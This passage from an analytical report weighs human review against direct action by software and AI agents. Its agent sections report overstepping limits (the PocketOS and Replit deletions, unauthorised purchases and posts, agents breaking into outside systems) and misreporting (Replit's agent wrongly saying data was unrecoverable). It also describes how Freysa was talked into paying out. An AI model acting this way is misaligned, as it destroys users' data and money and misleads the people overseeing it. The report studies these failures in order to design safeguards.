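effect of a deletion = change in later rule-breaking at the threshold ÷ change in the chance of deletion at the threshold

Suppose crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points, and people just above it later have an average of 0.06 fewer comments hidden or deleted than people just below it. The estimated effect of one deletion is then 0.06 ÷ 0.5, or 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted later.

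People without a recent violation whose comments fell just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted over the next week. Deletion reduced this by 0.12, or about half. It also made people comment less at first, but that effect faded within a month, while the reduction in rule-breaking lasted. In threads with up to 20 comments, deleting one also reduced rule-breaking by other participants. The researchers found no clear effect in longer threads, or from hiding comments instead of deleting them.

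The researchers studied one rule in one country, and only comments near the thresholds. They measured rule-breaking by what Facebook later hid or deleted, so someone who learned to word threats in a way the classifier missed would appear to have improved. Because Facebook already hid comments just below the deletion threshold, they mostly compared deletion with hiding. Deleting a comment rather than leaving it visible may have a larger effect than they found.

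Most importantly for directness, the researchers didn't compare software with human reviewers. A person who deleted the same comment just as quickly might have had the same effect. The result for short threads suggests that speed matters, because a reviewer who reaches the comment an hour later may arrive after the argument has grown. But they didn't vary the delay, so they couldn't say how long a platform can wait for a reviewer before the benefit disappears.

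## AI agents that make payments and change records

Moderation software acts only on the platform that runs it, but an AI agent can act on any service that accepts its credentials. In one task it might pay an invoice through a bank, cancel a booking with an airline and delete a file from cloud storage. Each service has its own rules about which actions it will carry out and which it can undo.

### How text becomes an action

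A language model only produces text, and other software turns some of that text into actions. As *AgentBound* (2025) explains, the model generates structured instructions, and software interprets them, runs the corresponding tool, and returns the result to the model. Each instruction, known as a tool call, names a tool and fills in the details the tool needs.

Suppose a plumber asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for £400.

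| Stage | What happens | Where approval could come in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruction | The plumber asks the agent to pay the invoice | She can say which actions need her consent |
| 2. Tool call | The model writes the name of a payment tool, the amount and an account number | The model can write her a question instead |
| 3. Agent software | The software turns the tool call into a request to the bank | It can show her the request and wait |
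| 4. Credential | The software attaches a token, which works like a password | It can make her unlock the token each time |
| 5. Bank's check | The bank checks that the token is valid and permits payments | The bank can ask her to confirm on her phone |
| 6. Execution | The bank sends £400 | The bank can hold the payment so that she can cancel it |
| 7. Result | "Payment sent" goes back to the model, which writes its next tool call | Too late for this payment |

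No money moves until stage 6, so a wrong payment can be stopped at several points, though some are more dependable than others. Approval at stages 1 and 2 depends on the model following an instruction, and Summer Yue lost control of her inbox when she relied on one. Approval at stage 3 works whatever the model writes, as long as every request passes through the software at that stage. Approval at stage 5 or 6 also covers requests that bypass that software. Prisma, which makes software for working with databases, has built in this kind of check. Its tool refuses the most destructive commands from agents until a human consents, but it must first detect that an agent sent them.

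The bank's check of the token shows that the token permits payments, but not that the plumber wanted this one. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) explains why permissions often allow actions that the person didn't want. Organisations grant permissions by role, which changes slowly, but assign work by task, which can change every hour. An agent asked to fix one automated process may therefore hold an account that can cancel every job in the project.

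If the plumber uses a chatbot instead, she does stages 3 to 5 herself. She copies the account number into her banking app, logs in, sees the payee's name and presses a button. Even if she does this without thinking, the app gives her several chances to notice a mistake, and it may show her information the chatbot didn't have. An agent usually contacts a service through its API, an interface for programs, which may have none of those screens, so removing the person can also remove safeguards that the service built for people.

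### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held the live data its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the data was on servers run by Railway, a cloud company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

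The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Without asking, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says he did not know that it also permitted deletions across the whole account. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token and the volume's ID, and Railway's API deleted the volume immediately without requiring confirmation.

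The volume held the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in.

PocketOS had given the agent written rules, and Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to the model and that services have to enforce limits themselves. He also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The confession is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, and the request itself is better evidence. The model wrote the confession afterwards, in answer to a question, and such an explanation can be plausible but wrong.

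Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches most of this. It adds that the company's dashboard, the website where people manage their servers, already delayed deletions by 48 hours, so someone who deleted the same volume there would have had time to change their mind.

The two accounts differ on what Railway's tokens allowed. Crane writes that every token had full permissions. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one limited to a single project and environment, but accepts that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. A token that worked only in staging would probably have protected the production database. But it would still have let a tool for managing domains delete storage in staging, and Crane also wanted tokens limited by type of action.

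It is harder to say whether requiring a person's approval would have prevented the deletion. The request identified the volume by a long string of characters that didn't mark it as production, so a reviewer could easily have missed that it was the wrong one. The reviewer would have been more likely to ask why a routine task involved deleting anything.

People can make the same mistake without an agent. Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the same API in *Postgress volume lost*, a post that doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and that the deletion was permanent, so Railway knew about the gap before Cursor's agent encountered it.

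### How much PocketOS lost

Reports differ on how much data PocketOS lost, mainly because they date from different days. On Saturday 25 April, Crane wrote that the company had restored a three-month-old backup and that all reservations made after that backup were gone. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes that post at length, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry dated 27 April, records "significant data loss".

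The same day, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that the restoration took about an hour and used separate disaster backups. Abdelwahab writes that the customer was running again "with all their data". Railway had an interest in reporting a full recovery, but it knew best what it had restored, and Crane's message supports its account. PocketOS seems to have lost access to its data for a weekend without losing the data permanently.

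The deletion still disrupted the rental companies' business that weekend. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover any of the data, so he had to act as though it couldn't.

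Railway then announced that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours, and that it would delay deleting backups too. But in June 2026 a customer deleted a live project with Railway's command-line tool and was told that such deletions were immediate and permanent (whoszsubham, 2026, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*). The April change may have covered single volumes but not whole projects, or the person who replied may have been out of date. A customer would have to test the delay on something disposable before depending on it.

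### The Replit deletion

A similar deletion had happened nine months earlier, in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a network for software businesses, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming platform, and posting about it on X. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

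The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he would have permanently lost data that was recoverable. A human operator can also be wrong about backups, but Lemkin was relying on the same system to do the work, report the damage and advise him on the repair.

Replit's agent already had access to the live database, so it didn't need to find a stray token. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also promised a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. At both companies, the instruction not to act was only text, and the main repairs were to the platform.

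Other companies may not get their data back. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server, so the show couldn't air.

### How often agents act unprompted

The broadest figures on how often AI agents act directly come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its API.

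By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Users may get tired of approving actions, and they may also come to trust the tool more.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to be moving from in the loop to on the loop. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which may be right, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and that can be ordinary collaboration. Interrupting can also help only during a long turn, such as the longest, which last 45 minutes, and can't stop a deletion that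 takes seconds.

Cursor's users see even fewer requests in one of its modes, where a classifier reviews doubtful actions. Cursor reports that this mode interrupts users in only about 7% of chats.

Among the tool calls from customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are reassuring but rough, because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic couldn't see what customers' own systems did before or after them. Whether an action is irreversible can also depend on details that aren't in the call. For example, the PocketOS deletion was permanent through Railway's API but would have been reversible through its website.

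Even when few calls are irreversible, many tasks can include an irreversible action. If each task took 50 calls and each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of tasks would include at least one irreversible action. Irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so the true share of tasks could be well below a third.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 AI agent tools from public repositories and used a language model to sort them into three kinds: tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something outside the model. Action tools made up 36% of the collection, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because developers adopted tools that control a browser or a whole computer.

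The download figures don't measure use, though, and they cover only about a fifth of the servers that provide these tools. The category of actions is also broad, ranging from editing a file in a sandbox to sending money. The figures show that developers increasingly equip agents to act, but not how many of those actions a person approves. Stein cites a separate survey in which 68% of organisations using agents typically let them take no more than ten steps before a human intervened.

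### Doing more than the user asked

The PocketOS agent was able to delete the volume but wasn't authorised to. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents take unauthorised actions. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and turned them into 286 test tasks. For each task, they recorded what the user had asked for, what would count as finishing, and which actions the user hadn't authorised.

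In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post from the user's account. One agent published sensitive code in a reply and then reported the correct fix, so an ordinary test would have counted this as a success.

The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and software to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. The rate was 19.1% in runs where the agent completed its task, so completing the task did not indicate that the agent had followed its instructions.

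The 19.2% that Zhang and colleagues report is closer to a failure rate under stress than a forecast for a normal working day. They built each of their 286 tasks around a known failure, added something that might lead the agent to repeat it, and deliberately left the unauthorised action technically possible. In 118 tasks, the addition was a malicious instruction planted in the material. Their statement that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one therefore applies only to tasks like these. Even for these tasks, the rate could be too low, because the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance and limited each run to five minutes.

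They also compared pairs of tasks that differed only in the source of the pressure. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with a malicious instruction and 23.5% of runs with an ordinary difficulty, such as a vague request or a permitted route that took more steps. In one example of a vague request, from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

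Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't ask. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, the software and the subject of the task. Keeping a person involved may explain it, but the agents chose when to ask, and a cautious agent might have stayed within its instructions anyway. The simulated user was also a better reviewer than most people, because it answered every question and always refused unauthorised actions.

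Agents often don't ask what a requester is allowed to see. *EAIR* (2026) tested agents that handle requests passed on by other agents in a company. In 90 test episodes, the agent could ask about the original requester's permissions. Agents asked a question in only six, always after reading the protected records, and every question was about business details such as which financial year applied. The setup encouraged agents to trust their colleagues, so an agent with a different prompt might check more often.

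Agents have also crossed boundaries outside simulations. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in security tests had broken into the systems of outside organisations.

### Agents that spend money wrongly

The number of servers offering public tools that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, according to Stein. Documented losses so far are mostly small, apart from cryptocurrency thefts.

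In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an agent from OpenAI, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen without asking him and had them delivered, for $31.43 including fees. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before completing a purchase, and acknowledged that the safeguard had failed. The safeguard relied on the model recognising that it was about to buy something, as approval at stage 2 of the plumber's payment does. If Fowler's card had required his confirmation, the order would have stopped there.

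An agent can also lose money gradually. In 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office, starting with about $1,000. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After about a month the business was worth less than $800. None of these decisions was dramatic, and a person approving each sale would have had to look up the cost price to see a reason to object.

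Other people can talk an agent into paying them. In November 2024, the makers of an agent called Freysa gave it a pot of cryptocurrency, instructed it never to release the money, and charged people to send it messages. After 481 failed attempts, someone told the agent that its tool for paying money out was for receiving money, and it used the tool to send about $47,000. This was a game with willing players, but Stein notes that criminals have manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Such transfers are especially dangerous because no bank can reverse them.

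### Consent when the buyer is absent

When a shopper presses "buy", the click is evidence that she agreed to the price. If an agent buys something while she is asleep, the shop and the bank need other evidence. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides it through mandates, which are records that the user signs digitally so that any later change can be detected.

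If the user is present, she signs a cart mandate for the exact items and price. If she will be absent, she signs an intent mandate that specifies what the agent may buy and on what conditions, such as a maximum price and a deadline. The agent can complete the purchase once the conditions are met. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. A merchant who doubts that an order matches the user's intent can ask her to come back and confirm it.

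Visa and Mastercard announced their own schemes, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Agent Pay, in April 2025. Both replace the card number with a token tied to an agent, so the agent never needs the number. Customers can limit what the agent buys, and Visa can use the information it receives about each purchase to block a payment or help settle a dispute.

These tokens and mandates carry information that PocketOS's token lacked. Railway could tell which account the token belonged to, but not that the owner had created it only for web domains. With an intent mandate, the merchant and the bank can compare the purchase with what the user signed.

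The comparison catches only the errors that the conditions rule out. Like the plan that the traveller to Lisbon approved in advance, a mandate with a £200 limit rules out a £240 fare but not a £180 ticket in a misspelt name. She could write stricter conditions, but the more she has to anticipate, the less work the agent saves her. If she signs "any travel under £1,000" to avoid the trouble, she consents to the purchase in name only.

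### Who bears the loss

The rules are clearest when a thief pays with stolen card details, with or without an agent. In the United States, a credit card holder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use. For unauthorised payments in general, the usual limit is €50 in the European Union and £35 in Britain, unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. The bank refunds the rest and, under card network rules, can often recover it from the merchant.

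A mistake by the user's own agent is different because the user gave it the card. US law treats credit card use as unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Debit card payments generally don't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card to the person who made them, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Both rules refer to a person, and it is unsettled how they apply to software that misunderstood its instructions. A signed mandate would help show what the user had authorised, but it wouldn't settle who is liable for the payment.

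By default, a buyer is bound by a purchase that their AI agent makes from a shop. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed the terms. Its official commentary treats such an agent as a tool and its user as responsible for the results. The commentary also notes that software might one day act autonomously, and leaves it to the courts to adapt the definition.

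Consumer law sometimes lets a buyer undo a purchase made by an AI agent. In Britain and the European Union, people who buy most goods online can cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. A buyer could return an unwanted toaster that an agent ordered, but may have to pay the postage. Flights and hotel rooms for fixed dates are exempt, so a traveller whose agent misspelt the name on a plane ticket would depend on the airline's own rules.

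## When removing the human reduces harm

Someone checking the traveller's booking might catch a misspelt name. She might also reject a correct booking, or approve it only after the fare has gone up. The argument that directness increases harm depends on reviewers preventing more harm than they cause. In some systems they cause more than they prevent, and removing them reduces harm.

### The break-even point

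A reviewer's false intervention rate, f, is the share of a system's right actions that she turns into wrong ones. If the system proposes N actions and a share p of them are wrong, she stops N·p·d wrong actions and spoils N·(1−p)·f right ones. Removing her therefore reduces the number of errors when:

(1 − p)·f > p·d

In the refund example, the software makes 200 mistakes and 9,800 right recommendations, and the clerk stops 120 of the mistakes. If she also wrongly overrules 120 right recommendations, she adds as many errors as she removes, so the break-even rate is 120 ÷ 9,800, or about 1.2%. A clerk who wrongly overrules 0.5% of the right recommendations leaves 129 errors in total, which is better than the software's 200. One who wrongly overrules 3% leaves 374, nearly twice as many as the software makes alone.

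The condition holds exactly when more than half of her interventions are wrong. This makes it easier to test, because the shop only has to recheck the cases where she disagreed with the software. At the break-even rate, that means rechecking 240 cases instead of 10,000.

The better the software, the less room she has for mistakes of her own. The table keeps her detection rate at 60%.

| Share of actions that are wrong | Wrong actions she stops, out of 10,000 proposed | Break-even false intervention rate |
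|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 6.7% |
| 2% | 120 | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 30 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 0.06% |

In practice, her detection rate would probably fall too as mistakes became rarer, which would push the break-even rate down further.

Few studies measure both d and f, but the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues comes close to doing so. Radiologists misclassified about a fifth of the images when the AI's suggestion was right, so f was about 20%. At that rate, the most experienced radiologists, with a detection rate of 46%, add more errors than they catch if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. For the least experienced, the threshold is 50%. Some of these errors may not have mattered to patients, because a different classification doesn't always lead to different treatment.

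The condition can also include how much harm each kind of error does, and the cost of waiting. Removal reduces harm when:

(1 − p)·f·S + w > p·d·W

Here W is the harm from a wrong action that takes effect, S is the harm from a right action that the reviewer spoils, and w is the harm per case from delay. Suppose a wrong refund costs £80, while a wrongly refused one costs £20 because the customer complains and eventually gets the money. Ignoring delay, the break-even rate rises from 1.2% to 4.9%. If refused customers instead leave for good and each costs the shop £240, the rate falls to 0.4%.

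Delay alone can make human review harmful on balance. The clerk's 120 catches save £9,600, or 96p for each of the 10,000 cases. If the wait does an average of £1 of harm per case, her review does more harm than good even if she never refuses a valid claim.

The harms can also fall on different people. A wrong refund costs the shop money, while a wrong refusal mostly hurts the customer, so a shop that counts only its own losses will keep a clerk who is too strict.

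### Insulin without a decision for every dose

Many people with diabetes have to decide several times a day how much insulin to take, and they can't adjust the dose while asleep. A closed-loop system takes over much of this work. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, a program calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it without the user having to approve it.

Most of these systems are hybrids, because the user still has to tell the system about meals. Injected insulin works slowly, so a program that waits for glucose to rise after lunch gives the insulin late. Brown and colleagues (2019) tested a hybrid system for six months in people with type 1 diabetes. Those who used it spent more of the day in the target glucose range than those who had a pump and a sensor without automatic dosing.

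Later trials removed the announcement too. *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (Daly, Boughton and colleagues, 2023) compared such a system with standard insulin therapy in 26 adults, who used each for eight weeks in random order. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* describes a similar trial in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. They spent 20 days on each treatment while living as usual.

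In the dialysis trial, patients were in the target glucose range 52.8% of the time with the closed loop and 37.7% with standard therapy, a difference of about three and a half hours a day. Time spent too low also fell slightly, from a median of 0.2% to 0.1%, which matters because a system could raise time in range by giving more insulin and causing dangerous lows. One patient had a severe low during the closed-loop period, when the closed loop was not operating.

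The trial was small and short, and everyone knew which treatment they were on. The closed-loop program also used a faster insulin and continuous glucose readings, which the researchers hid from patients during standard therapy. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra information and the faster insulin rather than from removing the person. But nobody could act on a reading every few minutes, day and night, so the extra information is useful partly because the program doesn't depend on a person to act on it.

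### Pulling up for the pilot

A fighter pilot can faint during a hard turn, or fly into the ground while concentrating on a target. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning to pull up, so the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began installing on F-16 fighters in 2014, performs the manoeuvre itself. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is about to become unavoidable, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot.

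In this case the software checks the pilot, so false interventions come from the software. An unnecessary pull-up could spoil an attack or endanger another aircraft, so the designers made the system wait until a competent pilot would already have reacted. They also let the pilot override it.

The main evidence for the system is a series of recorded flights in which it recovered an aircraft from a dive. The recordings are convincing for those individual flights, particularly if the pilot was unconscious, but they aren't a controlled comparison and don't show how often the system intervenes when it shouldn't.

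### Driverless taxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, reports a comparison by researchers outside Waymo.

The comparison was difficult because people leave about half of all crashes unreported, while companies with driverless cars must report even minor ones. The researchers therefore read the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places would have had about 200 over that distance, so Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. Waymo's count could easily have been 50 or 80 by chance, but it is very unlikely that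 it would have been 200.

Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers. Reportable crashes were 76% less frequent in Phoenix, 71% less frequent in Los Angeles and 35% less frequent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, they were 4% more frequent.

The researchers had to judge which crashes were reportable, and a different standard would change the percentages. The human average also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would come closer to Waymo's rate.

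Peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's own staff also found fewer crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles and 11 types of crash. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which reviews this research, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier study by the company, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries and 55% fewer crashes that the police recorded. Waymo has an interest in these results, so the agreement with IIHS is valuable, although IIHS also relied on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied.

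Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers doesn't extend to driverless cars in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track, and found that it crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as the average human driver.

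All these studies compare software with people who drive unaided. A strict test of directness would compare the same software with and without a supervising driver. IIHS identified 25 reportable crashes in which a person was supervising a Waymo car, but it doesn't give the mileage driven with a supervisor, so we can't calculate a crash rate. The crash of Uber's test car in Tempe shows why a supervisor may add little safety, but a good one might still make a Waymo car safer than it is alone.

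Waymo hasn't removed people completely. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time, for a fleet that then had roughly 3,000 cars. They don't watch or steer the cars. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends them a question, usually gets an answer within seconds, and can reject the advice. A response team can move a stopped car forward at walking pace, but Waymo told Congress that it had done this only in training. So no human is in or on the loop during ordinary driving, but the crash figures are for cars that can get human help.

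### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Research on bail comes closer to the right comparison because it examines what a reviewer adds to an algorithm's recommendations. American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. In many courts, they receive a risk score estimating how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime, along with a recommendation to release or detain, which they can overrule.

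An influential study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) concluded that an algorithm could do substantially better than judges working alone at deciding whom to release before trial. But no court had let the algorithm decide. The researchers simulated its results on past cases, which is hard because outcomes are missing for everyone a judge detained. If the algorithm would have released one of those people, nobody knows whether that person would have come back for trial.

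Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, had the same problem when they studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They relied on the courts' nearly random assignment of cases, which gives each judge a similar mix of defendants. Suppose one judge releases 70% of low-risk defendants and 10% of those cause trouble, while a more lenient judge releases 90% and 12% cause trouble. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 13%. The researchers made such estimates at many levels of risk, then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so a judge didn't look worse merely for being lenient.

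Overruling the algorithm increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have done better by overruling it at random.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and years of experience, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became stricter with low-risk defendants after a different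 defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

A reviewer's private knowledge can therefore improve decisions, as with the refund clerk who has heard about the flooded depot, but most of these judges used theirs badly. A court that wanted to keep only the useful overrides would have to identify the judges who make them, and it couldn't do that from the judges' experience or how often they disagree with the algorithm.

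The estimate still depends on extending those lines correctly, and on misconduct being the right thing to measure. The second assumption is fairly safe because the law requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only violent crimes. But no judges were replaced in the study, and full automation might change how lawyers and police behave. A defendant may also be entitled to have a person hear him, even if that person predicts misconduct badly.

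Other research cited by Angelova and colleagues is mixed. Hiring managers who often overruled a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

### When people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, much as the refund clerk does.

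The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the algorithm alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54).

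One research team ran the same experiment on several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on both of the tasks below.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The break-even condition explains the difference. Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI got 27 wrong and the combination got 31 wrong, so people changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the bird task, errors fell from 27 to 10. People must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, a detection rate of 63% or more, and changed few of the right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

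This weakens the case for human review as a general safeguard. People help most where they are better than the software, but companies usually automate a task once the software performs as well as people do. In these experiments, neither better explanations nor showing how confident the AI was solved the problem.

The type of task also mattered. Combining humans and AI reduced performance when people had to choose between fixed options, as they do when reviewing an action (g = −0.27). It seemed to improve performance when they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), although that gain could be due to chance.

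Almost all of this research predates today's AI systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across the 420 papers they collected, human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers tested the AI alone. The team checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Because peer review is slow, many of the experiments probably tested models that companies have since replaced.

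Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Those experiments may also have differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause. But the result fits the hybrid insulin systems, in which the user reports meals, which the sensor can't detect in advance, and the program handles the dosing between them.

These are averages over accuracy, speed and quality in experiments where mistakes had few consequences. An AI that outperforms the human-AI combination on average could still make a mistake that a person would have stopped.

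### What an average can hide

Severe failures are hard to spot and measure because they are rare. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that researchers need far fewer miles to compare minor collisions than serious ones, because minor collisions happen much more often. By the end of 2025, after about 170 million driverless miles, Waymo reported about three crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer than the 38 it expected from human drivers. The difference is too large to be luck, but three crashes are too few to show much about which situations are most dangerous.

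Waymo reports that its cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have had none about 30% of the time. The evidence on milder crashes is much stronger, with 86% fewer crashes involving injuries than human drivers would have had.

Crash figures miss some dangerous behaviour, such as passing a stopped school bus, because the car usually hits nobody. In Austin, the school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, including one that drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo told the US road safety regulator that it had installed a fix on every affected car by November 2025. But according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the violations happened after that,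 and the regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and without their rate on the same streets we can't tell whether they or Waymo's cars do it more often.

The buses also show how a shared fault makes a fleet's errors more correlated than those of separate drivers. If 1,000 drivers each have an independent 1% chance of crashing on a given day, about ten crash every day. If 1,000 copies of one program all crash on one day in 100 and never crash on the others, the average is the same, but no city has enough ambulances for 1,000 crashes in one day.

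Real fleets are much less correlated than this, and human errors aren't fully independent, since snow or a public holiday affects many drivers at once. But a milder version happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and waiting cars added to the congestion. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, adds that some of the cars blocked each other.

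Part of this harm came from the cars waiting for human reviewers, which is the w in the break-even condition. A reviewer who takes seconds on a normal day can take much longer when every car needs her at once. If the cars hadn't requested reviews, there would have been no backlog, but some might have driven into a junction when they shouldn't have.

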